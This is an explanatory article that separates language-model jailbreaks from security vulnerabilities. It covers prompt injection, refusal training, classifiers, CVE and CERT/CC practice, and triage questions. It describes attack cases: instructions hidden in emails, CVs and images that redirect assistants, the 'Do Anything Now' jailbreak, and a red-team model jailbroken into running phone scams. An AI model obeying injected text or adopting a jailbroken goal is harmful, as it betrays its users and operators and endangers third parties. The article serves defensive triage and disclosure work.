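# Jailbreaks of language models and how they differ from security vulnerabilities

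## What a jailbreak is and what security staff mean by a vulnerability

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to make a language model produce output its developer meant it to withhold, such as instructions for making a poison or a program for breaking into a network. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, define jailbreaks as techniques for getting around the safeguards that developers put on their models, and report that researchers keep finding them. A security vulnerability, an older concept, is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to read, change or block something without authorization.

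Software companies have had decades to work out how to receive reports of vulnerabilities, score them, patch them and pay the people who find them. The same teams now receive reports of jailbreaks, which don't fit these procedures well because a jailbreak usually gets a model to produce prohibited content without giving anyone unauthorized access to a system.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model generates text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a number. The model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete.

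A model trained only this way would continue any text in any direction. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on conversations in which each message is labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, lists five roles for these labels. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, user messages from the person using the application, and assistant messages from the model. Tool messages contain what other programs return, such as the contents of a web page.

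A developer building a customer service chatbot for a shop might write a page of instructions telling the model to be polite and stick to orders and returns. A customer then types a question and attaches a receipt. The customer sees only the question and a reply, but the model receives the instructions, the question and the receipt joined end to end. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection*, a collection of blog posts, that at this point everything becomes one long list of integers, with no difference between instructions and user input.

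OpenAI still wants its models to rank the sources by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from tools and quoted documents has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. Because nothing in the token loop enforces this ranking, the model has to learn it in training, and it learns it imperfectly.

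Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models track who is speaking. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model is assigning to each token. When they ran a conversation about gardening through OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning. The same passages scored 83% with every role label removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as user text. Since the labels made almost no difference, models seem to work out who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds.

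### How safeguards work and why rewording can beat them

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals until refusing becomes its most likely response to requests of that kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Helping with a bomb would break a hard rule. Politeness is only a default, so a user who asks the model to insult them and gets insults hasn't jailbroken it.

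A system prompt is a set of written instructions that comes before the conversation. Developers often put safety rules there as well, and they can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's connection to the image generator DALL-E 3, where the prompt included various restrictions on what the pictures could show. Such restrictions are weak because the token loop handles them as text in the same sequence as the words of a user who wants to get round them.

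A classifier is an automated system, separate from the model, that checks the request, the answer or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreaker who gets the model to comply must still get past the classifier. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, adds unlearning as another safeguard, which is training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from a model altogether. Developers can also restrict who may use a model and monitor accounts for misuse.

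Refusal training and classifiers both rely on the text of a request, and people can phrase a request in far more ways than any developer can train on. OpenAI concedes that "no training process can cover everything", and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. For instance, a model might have learned to refuse certain words when the developer wanted it to refuse a certain purpose. It may then fail to refuse a request that has the same purpose but uses different words.

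*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of this from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their faults. The team tested a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the malicious instructions were in an image. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of wording alone. They wrote attacks that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase each one to remove that style but keep the argument. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would hardly notice the difference between the two versions.

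Sometimes a reworded request asks for something different from the original, which makes it hard to say whether it bypassed the model's safeguards. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, relays an example from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 some code with known or deliberately planted faults. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. With several manual steps, the researchers then turned the repairs into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris thinks the model worked as intended, since repairing code is a routine part of defenders' work, and Willison agrees.

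While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better. Following instructions better makes a model more useful, but it may also make the model easier to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is itself a set of instructions. Better training doesn't obviously remove this tension.

### What security staff protect

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, so a clinic's patients can see their own test results but their neighbours can't. Integrity means that data and programs change only when someone authorised changes them, so only the account holder or the bank can change the balance of a bank account. Availability means that a system works when its legitimate users need it, as a ticket machine should on a Monday morning.

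NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions of a vulnerability in its online glossary. One covers "a bug, flaw, weakness, or exposure" that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another covers any weakness that someone could exploit to violate a system's security policy. A developer that wrote its content rules into its security policy could call every jailbreak a vulnerability under the second definition, but that would be much harder to justify under the first.

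Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system, and a patch as an action or tool that removes or reduces the vulnerability. If a website lets anyone log in with a blank password, the missing check is the vulnerability, a script that uses it to break into a thousand accounts is an exploit, and the corrected login code is the patch.

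The standard meaning of "attack" also fits jailbreaks awkwardly. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot typically has an account and types into the box the company provides, so their access is authorised even though the answer they seek is forbidden.

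NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy, according to the OECD's summary. For generative AI, the taxonomy also includes "misuse violations", which Cisco, the network equipment company, describes as attempts to produce output that could harm other people, for example by using prompts to get past a model's defences. Microsoft's red team similarly distinguishes security impacts, such as stolen data or passwords, from safety impacts, such as hate speech or other illegal and harmful content.

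### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions against the intent of its operator or user. In the direct form, the person using an application types the text. Willison's usual example is a translation app that stops translating into French and talks like a pirate because a user told it to. In the indirect form, a third party hides the text in something the model will read later. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant shows its user a malicious link. The user, who only asked for a summary, may lose data or end up with malware on their computer.

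People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking because both use crafted text and both exploit the fact that everything reaches the model in a single sequence. A prompt injection can also jailbreak a model by overriding safety rules that an application keeps in its system prompt, and Willison notes that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection.

Published definitions add to the confusion because they disagree about whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text. Under his definition, a person who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model outside such an application is only jailbreaking it. In NIST's earlier wording, reported by Swaney (2024), direct prompt injection is any user prompt that causes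 a model to perform unintended or unauthorised actions, which includes practically every jailbreak.

Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has a separate code for each, but confusion persists in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues titled their image case "jailbreaking" but gave it the code for prompt injection, and used the jailbreak code for another case in the same paper. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a researcher describes misunderstanding the distinction until a discussion on X that included Willison.

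Willison cares about the distinction because the stakes differ. An email containing injected instructions could make a digital assistant forward its owner's password resets to a stranger. Willison wrote in March 2024 that the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and that real help with a crime was a theoretical worst case. Models can do a good deal more now, so this low estimate of the risk from jailbreaks has held up less well than the distinction.

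### An SQL injection beside a jailbreak

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and SQL injection is among the best understood vulnerabilities. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers look up an order by its number. The site's code pastes whatever the customer types into a command that retrieves the matching order from the database. An attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a number, changing the command's condition so that every order matches. The database processes the attacker's text as part of the shop's command and returns the names and addresses of all the shop's customers.

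That is a failure of confidentiality. A different fragment could alter or delete the records, which would be a failure of integrity or availability. The well-known repair is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command and the customer's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command, whatever it contains.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a subscriber how to make a dangerous chemical, but answers after the subscriber rewords the question a few times. Nobody else's data has leaked, neither the records nor the model has changed, and the service is still running for everyone else. Any harm depends on what the subscriber does with the answer outside the product. There is also no faulty line of code to correct, because the model continued the text, as it always does.

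*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating prompt injection as ordinary security work. Like SQL injection, prompt injection turns data into a command, as when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's AI system approves it. But a database handles data and commands differently, and a parameterised query can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but neither measure builds the distinction into the underlying technology. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

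The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can always trick it into misusing, and using ordinary, non-AI controls to limit what it can do. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' email should not have access to privileged tools. This is sound advice for prompt injection, but it helps less with a jailbroken chatbot, which can do harm without tools if the answer itself is dangerous.

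### From phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones. Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007, ran only software that Apple allowed, and hobbyists soon found ways to remove the restrictions. They called this jailbreaking, after the "jails" that confine a program to one part of a Unix computer. In 2010 US copyright authorities made it legal for people to jailbreak their own phones.

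Phone jailbreaks generally depended on real vulnerabilities. To use one from 2010, the owner only had to visit a web page, which exploited a fault in how the phone handled fonts in PDF files. A criminal could have used the same fault in a web page to take over a stranger's phone, and Apple patched it within two weeks.

Chatbot users adopted the word "jailbreak" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when they began sharing prompts that were supposed to free it from its rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which the security researcher Joseph Thacker, quoted by SecurityWeek, singled out from the real-world examples in a NIST report. The word still meant a user getting around the maker's restrictions, but it no longer implied a fault in the software. Three years earlier, in a Microsoft guide to sorting reports about AI systems, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues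 (2019) had described queries crafted to make a system do a task its creator never intended. They classed these as abuse, to be handled by taking down accounts.

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The company understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, the same code-repair exchange that Moussouris later reviewed. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow", meaning that it unlocked only one or a few kinds of request, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of them. It added that other public models could find the same faults in the code without a jailbreak.

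## Deciding whether a report is a jailbreak or a security vulnerability

In the Fable 5 case, the researchers supplied the code themselves, and the dispute was over what the model should have agreed to do with it. Some other reports that describe a clever prompt turn out to involve a real break-in. Whoever triages these reports has to tell jailbreaks from break-ins early, because a break-in usually needs an engineer who can fix the flaw in the product, while a jailbreak needs the people who train the model and run its classifiers.

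The result of an attack is a safer guide than the technique for deciding whether a report describes a jailbreak or a security vulnerability. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use almost the same words, and published definitions disagree about which is which. If a product gives one customer's records to another, it has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used a SQL query or a prompt in English.

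### Four questions

These questions, asked in order, will sort most reports:

1. Did anyone gain data or powers they were not authorised to have?
2. Who is the victim: another user, the operator, or someone outside the system?
3. Did the product lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, or did the model only break a content rule?
4. Did it take a crafted prompt, or would a plain request have done?

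"Data" must mean information that someone holds and controls, such as another customer's messages, the operator's files or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. If it included anything a model can write, every forbidden answer would count as stolen data, and the question couldn't separate jailbreaks from security vulnerabilities. Powers include running commands on the operator's servers or sending mail from someone else's account. If anyone gained either data or powers, the report describes a security vulnerability, and the remaining questions only help decide who should deal with it.

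If only the person who typed the prompt sees the result, any harm that follows happens outside the product. But if another user sees it or loses something because of it, the product has failed to keep its users separate. The operator can be a victim in either way. Someone who copies its customer list has breached its security, while a user who posts a screenshot of a rude reply has only embarrassed it.

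Asking about security properties identifies attacks in which nobody gains anything. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) gives the example of DeepSloth, an attack on models that save money by stopping their calculations early when an input is easy. An attacker can send inputs that prevent early stopping until the service runs out of capacity. No data leaks and the model breaks no content rule, but the service is no longer available to other customers.

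Whether the prompt was crafted matters only after the other answers have ruled out a security problem. If a plain request for a poison recipe produces one, nobody has bypassed anything, and the report describes a gap in the safeguards. Such a gap may be more urgent than a jailbreak, since anyone could come across it. Or the developer may have meant to allow the answer, which was roughly Moussouris's view of the Fable 5 exchange.

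Jailbreaks and vulnerabilities are harder to tell apart when a developer gives some users more access than others. Suppose vetted security researchers can use a model with fewer refusals, and an ordinary subscriber gets help meant only for them. If the subscriber fooled the check on their account, the check has a vulnerability. If they only reworded a question to the standard model, their account has the same permissions as before and the model failed to refuse a request, so "jailbreak" is still the better label. But the more a developer relies on refusals to separate classes of customer, the more a jailbreak resembles a breach of access control.

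### Six reports

| Report | Unauthorised gain? | Victim | What was lost | Sort as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a chatbot swear | No | At most the operator's reputation | A content rule | Jailbreak, if the rule was firm and the prompt crafted |
| A user obtains weapon instructions | No | People outside the system | A content rule | Jailbreak, or a gap in the safeguards if a plain request worked |
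| A user gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt | Only if the prompt held secrets | The operator | Possibly confidentiality | Usually not a vulnerability |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward the inbox | Yes | Another user | Confidentiality | Security vulnerability |
| Code escapes a model's sandbox | Yes | The operator and perhaps other users | Integrity, and often confidentiality | Security vulnerability |
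| A jailbreak serves as one step in stealing data | Yes | Whoever the data belonged to | Confidentiality | Vulnerability where the data leaked, with the jailbreak logged separately |

The swearing chatbot would count as a security vulnerability instead of a jailbreak if an attacker could make it swear at other people. For example, an attacker might hide text in a shared document that makes the assistant insult every colleague who opens it. The words are no worse, but the attacker has changed what other people get from the product, which is a loss of integrity.

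The weapon instructions get the same label as the swearing because the test sorts reports by kind, not severity. Working weapon instructions could do more harm than most software faults, so a sorter who reads "not a security vulnerability" as "not urgent" could make a very serious mistake.

People disagree most about whether a revealed system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's current classification for AI systems says it does not, but VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE identifiers, treats it as one. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a record for REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree whose chat assistant would disclose its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. The record lists the fault under the Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* and rates it 5.3 out of 10, on the grounds that the instructions help attackers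 write further injections. Microsoft's rule is the better default because the system prompt reaches the model in the same sequence as the user's text, so no operator should rely on it staying secret. An operator who put a password in the prompt does have a confidentiality problem, and should remove the password and change it.

In the forwarded inbox case, the user did nothing wrong and the attacker never touched the product directly. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a public database listing, includes a similar case in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a project's internal discussion of a bug or task. The reporter submitted the flaw through GitLab's regular bug bounty, and it received an ordinary CVE record with a score of 6.4.

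A sandbox is an environment meant to run code without letting it reach the rest of the machine. Many assistants run code for their users in one, so a report that someone ran code there describes a feature. If the code reached the host machine or another customer's files, the sandbox has a security vulnerability and needs to be fixed. This is true whether the user wrote the code, the user tricked the model into writing it, or the model wrote it unprompted, because the same code would have escaped in each case.

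A report that someone used a jailbreak to steal data may or may not describe a vulnerability in the jailbroken product. Suppose a bank's assistant can look up any account, and only an instruction in the system prompt restricts customers to their own. If a customer jailbreaks the assistant and reads a stranger's balance, the vulnerability is the missing access check, which the bank can add without making the model any harder to jailbreak. Suppose instead that a thief jailbreaks a chatbot into writing malware and uses the malware to steal a hospital's data. The hospital may well have a vulnerability, but the chatbot's developer has only a jailbreak to fix, and fixing it won't secure the hospital's network.

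### Microsoft's and Red Hat's schemes

Microsoft publishes a list of AI vulnerabilities with severity ratings and, on the same page, a list of content problems without ratings. It rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains. Injected instructions that let an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, are Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click something. The forwarded inbox would be Critical if the assistant read the email and acted on it on its own. Microsoft uses the same two levels for inputs an attacker has subtly altered, such as an image changed so that a model mislabels it.

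The list also covers attackers who use a model's answers to work out something secret, and it rates severity by how sensitive that information is. Reconstructing individual records from the training data is Important if the data was confidential, Moderate if it was general and Low if it was public. Building a working copy of a confidential model from its answers is Critical. An attacker might do either by asking questions through the normal interface, as a jailbreaker does. Someone sorting reports would miss these attacks if they dismissed every report of someone "only prompting the model".

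The content list has eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, false information about elections, unequal treatment of demographic groups and inappropriate language. For a report in one of these categories, Microsoft decides only whether it is in scope for investigation. It considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. It focuses on finished services rather than experimental ones.

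Two of the categories have stricter requirements. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm has to contain information that is not readily available to the public, so text that a chatbot repeats from an encyclopedia wouldn't qualify. "Malicious uses" covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm. Before asking anyone for evidence, a sorter must also know that Microsoft's Security Response Center cannot accept reports of material showing child sexual abuse and directs people to other reporting forms.

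The drawback is that a jailbreak that produces a slur and one that produces a route to a nerve agent can both count as "in scope", with no rating to show which to handle first. Microsoft says it does not give ratings "at this stage", so it may add them later.

Microsoft announced an earlier version of its classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. That version put a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker saw it, and Microsoft asked researchers to send such reports to the product's feedback channel, like any other non-security bug. This makes sense for an insult but not for weapon instructions, which an attacker can use without anyone else seeing them. The same version listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, a decision Microsoft has since reversed.

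One point from Microsoft's older post is still useful. Being able to insert text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. For example, nothing has gone wrong if an assistant summarises an email and mentions that it contains odd instructions.

Red Hat, which supplies AI models along with its other software, makes the distinction more bluntly. It classifies a weakness as a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It classifies unexpected behaviour as a safety issue if it damages none of these and falls outside the purpose stated in the model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's intended uses and limits. Red Hat associates safety issues with harmful content and writes, "We do not classify AI safety issues as security vulnerabilities."

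Red Hat's severity ratings show that the cause of bad output can matter more than the output itself. The lowest rating covers attackers who poison a model by training it further on harmful data, so that it later gives wrong or malicious answers. A user who talks an unaltered model into giving the same answers has found a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. This distinction is sound because the poisoner has altered the product for everyone who uses it. Relying on the model card to separate the two is less satisfactory, because a vague description of the model's purpose leaves the boundary unclear.

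### When a fault gets a CVE identifier

CVE identifiers let vendors, customers and researchers be sure they are discussing the same fault. Numbering authorities, many of them software companies covering their own products, assign the identifiers. These authorities follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Like NIST's broader definition, this second part could include jailbreaks if content rules count as security policy. Another rule seems to exclude them, because authorities should not count behaviour that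 has no security impact. But the examples of security impact end with "another violation of security policy", so the answer still depends on whether content rules count as security policy.

A clearer rule is that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The rule fits malware scanners well, and a classifier that screens prompts is also an imperfect detector. Rewording a request until the classifier lets it through would not count as a vulnerability, but a coding error that sends some requests around the classifier would. The older wording, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". That might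 have applied to a developer that boasted about its classifier, but the new version drops the example.

The CVE Program also leaves much to judgment. The authorities that assign its identifiers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. They should agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability. If they still can't decide after an honest effort, they should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. So a developer that wanted CVE identifiers for jailbreaks of its models could probably get them.

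OpenAI assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products. Its policy of 20 November 2025 covers technical faults that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities", and encourages people to report them through dedicated channels.

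OpenAI also doesn't assign CVE identifiers to many faults that are plainly security vulnerabilities. It generally assigns them for software it distributes, which customers may need to update, but not for problems on its own servers. A serious vulnerability in the servers behind ChatGPT might therefore never get a CVE record, so a missing record doesn't mean that a fault was harmless or only a matter of content. Amazon, by contrast, published a CVE record on 25 November 2026 for Kiro Web, its hosted programming tool, although it had already fixed the fault and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

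NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against assigning CVE identifiers to models. It treats a model as a file of numbers. The code around the model loads the file, controls who may query it and decides what happens to the answers, and that code is where someone can find and patch a fault. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the application that passed it an unsafe query is at fault. Likewise, if a malicious model file runs code as it loads, the weakness is in the loading software or the file format.

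NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before giving a model an identifier. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. The one exception is a model that an attacker has poisoned during training, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track and remove. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checking where models and data come from will often work better.

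On jailbreaks, NVIDIA argues that the model "applies its parameters as trained" and that the application failed to detect or limit the hostile prompt. The same argument would excuse any faulty program, since it also carries out its instructions as written. Developers train models to refuse, and a jailbreak defeats that training. NVIDIA has a stronger case with the question about security properties, because a jailbroken model may well have failed at its intended function without exposing anyone's data or interrupting anyone's service.

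An identifier for "models can be jailbroken" would be too general to be useful, but a more specific vulnerability record may still need to name a model. The Kiro Web fault let an attacker run commands in a subscriber's environment only when the tool's agent ran on certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. In the Common Weakness Enumeration listing, Amazon's record is attached to the application, as NVIDIA would want, but customers needed the model's name to know whether they had been exposed.

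NVIDIA's position on memorised training data is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. NVIDIA regards a model that outputs private records as behaving as expected, and leaves the remedy to the surrounding system. Microsoft rates the same event as a vulnerability of up to Important severity. The two positions can both hold, because a service can have a vulnerability even if nobody assigns an identifier to the model inside it. Microsoft's approach is safer for sorting reports, because confidential data has reached a person with no right to it.

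Most of these rules come from companies that would have to publish more records under the opposite rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But a working group of the CVE Program reached a similar view. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group was drafting a playbook on when faults in AI products should get identifiers, and stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

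The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection that 32 CVE records cite. The entry warns that the root cause of a jailbreak "might be a different weakness", but doesn't name one. One of the 32 records, from December 2026, concerns a fault in how IBM's operating system for business servers calls a software library, and its description doesn't mention prompts. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a bypass of the chatbot's safeguards that led to unintended disclosure of information. The CVE record is justified if that information was confidential, but the bypass alone would not have been enough.

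### Jailbreaks published as vulnerabilities

Some security professionals publish jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. On 30 January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) as note VU#733789. CERT/CC is a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated reports between researchers and software companies, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors its notes.

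The center's staff called the fault a "jailbreak vulnerability". They warned that an attacker could get instructions for making weapons or drugs, or produce phishing emails and malware in bulk, using a legitimate service to conceal the activity. OpenAI had known of the report since 16 December. A spokesperson thanked the center and said OpenAI was constantly working to make its models more robust against exploits, "including jailbreaks". The center recorded that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

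One test result supports calling the jailbreak a vulnerability better than any of the warnings do. When CERT Coordination Center staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt and displayed a message that it violated the usage policies. It then answered the prompt anyway, several times in a row. The detector had apparently worked, but this didn't prevent an answer. That looks like a fault in how the parts were connected, which is close to the exception in the CVE rules for a badly implemented safeguard.

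The CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* on 25 April 2025 as VU#667211. One jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the other worked on all of these except Meta AI. Because nearly identical wording worked across the services, the center concluded that they shared a systemic weakness. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought that the number of services affected raised the risk.

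DeepSeek was the only company whose formal statement appeared in the note. It had looked into an example that seemed to expose internal parameters and a system prompt, and found that the model had made them up. Since no information had leaked, DeepSeek considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Anyone classifying a report of a leaked system prompt should also check whether someone gained unauthorised data, because a model can invent a convincing prompt.

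The standard form for a vulnerability note was poorly suited to this disagreement. The CERT Coordination Center's description listed DeepSeek among the services affected by the jailbreak, but its vendor table listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected". The other six companies in the table, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were listed as "Unknown" with no statement, although the center reported that various vendors had altered their services. With ordinary software, customers can use such a table to see which products to update, but this one gave them very little to act on.

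Neither note lists a CVE identifier. Cattell and Ghosh describe a precedent involving Cylance, a malware detector based on machine learning. Researchers found a way to get malicious files past it, and CERT/CC published a note, but the fault never received a CVE. The criteria for a note are evidently looser, so a note can cover a problem that several companies ought to hear about even if it doesn't meet the stricter definition used for CVEs.

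The case for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities rests partly on an analogy. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability, with the model's safety training as the control that the attacker defeats. The newsletter adds that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, people need a standard way to discuss their severity. That is a good reason to have a severity scale, but people can rate jailbreaks on one without calling them vulnerabilities.

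Another, more practical argument is that security teams have an inbox and deadlines, and they usually reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many AI vendors offer no official way to report a jailbreak. If the security team at such a vendor treats jailbreaks as "out of scope", nobody reads the report. The April note reached seven companies, more than most researchers could reach alone.

The CVE Program accepts in its rules that changes in society can create new types of vulnerability, such as protocols that send text unencrypted, which people once tolerated and now consider a fault. It must also consider changing the rules if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue. Attitudes to jailbreaks could change in the same way, especially if models become dangerous enough that developers treat refusals as a security control. For now, the narrower use of "vulnerability" works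 better, because operators can tell from it whether their own data and users are at risk. Jailbreaks then need a separate reporting channel, with staff who respond to reports.

### One category for every flaw

Some problems fit neither label. Suppose a model that screens loan applications is biased against a group its auditor never examined. Nobody attacked the model or gained access to anything, and the model broke no content rule, so none of the four questions covers the problem. To handle such cases, Cattell and Ghosh propose replacing vulnerability reports with reports of flaws, a broader category, through a process they call coordinated flaw disclosure.

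They argue that procedures for software vulnerabilities suit machine learning badly. A traditional vulnerability either exists or doesn't, while a model may misbehave on some fraction of attempts, with no clear point at which someone has "exploited" it. People also expect models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email has almost no value, and even thousands of missed emails may call for little more than new training data. But a report describing an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. A single case is also worth reporting if the output is unacceptable enough to the developer.

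The spam example applies fairly well to jailbreaks. One forbidden answer may be an accident, but a developer has to deal with a method that produces them on demand. Whoever sorts the reports should therefore ask the reporter for the method as well as the screenshot.

A language model's intended behavior is harder to establish than that of ordinary software. Cattell and Ghosh point to Facebook's moderation system, where models and human reviewers apply an intricate rulebook to billions of people. An outsider can compile examples that look damning but reflect only the normal error rate. The company can also dismiss a valid report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and Ghosh propose that developers state a model's scope and intent in its model card, and that an adjudication process decide whether a reported flaw is valid. This would protect reporters from developers who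 judge reports about their own models, but it would depend on model cards being specific enough to hold developers to.

If every report is filed under a single broad category such as "flaw", nobody can tell from the label what to do next. A leaking inbox may need an engineer within the hour. A biased loan model needs a statistician and perhaps weeks of testing, and weapon instructions need someone who can judge the chemistry. If all three arrive in one queue as "flaws", somebody still has to sort them, and will end up asking much the same questions. The broad term is most useful when reports come in, because an outsider who has found something wrong shouldn't have to settle a dispute about definitions before anyone will read the report.

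*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes an existing system of this kind, a reporting service for AI flaws in general that draws on experience with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The service can pass reports on to CERT/CC. Specialists there review each report and, where it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. They can issue a CVE identifier or a vulnerability note, so the person reporting a flaw no longer has to know which it deserves.

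## Working out what harm the output could do

A developer that has labelled a report a jailbreak still has to work out how urgent it is. The output can do harm only if somebody believes it, passes it on or acts on it, so staff have to trace the steps from the text to an injury and ask how likely each one is. Bullwinkel and colleagues plan Microsoft's tests in roughly this way, working back from what could go wrong in the world to the attacks that might cause it. They think this is more likely to uncover realistic problems than starting from attack techniques. They also point out that the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a failure could do much more damage.

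One of their tests shows how many steps there can be between a model's output and actual harm. The team jailbroke a model into adopting the goal of scamming people, then connected it to software that turned its text into a lifelike voice and the other person's speech back into text, creating an automated phone scammer. A criminal using it would still need phone numbers, a victim who believed the voice, and a way to collect the money. The test is good evidence that the technical part works, but it doesn't show how many people would fall for the scam.

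The steps depend on whom the output harms.

| Output | Whom it harms | What must happen next | One answer or many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice | The user | The user acts on it | One may be enough for a fact such as a dose; encouragement tends to build up over many |
| Threats or abuse | A chosen target | The user sends or posts it | One for a threat, many for a campaign |
| A scam script | A chosen target | The target believes it and hands over money or passwords | One script can serve for many targets; a live conversation takes many answers |
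| A sexual image of a real person | The person shown | Almost nothing, though sharing makes it worse | One |
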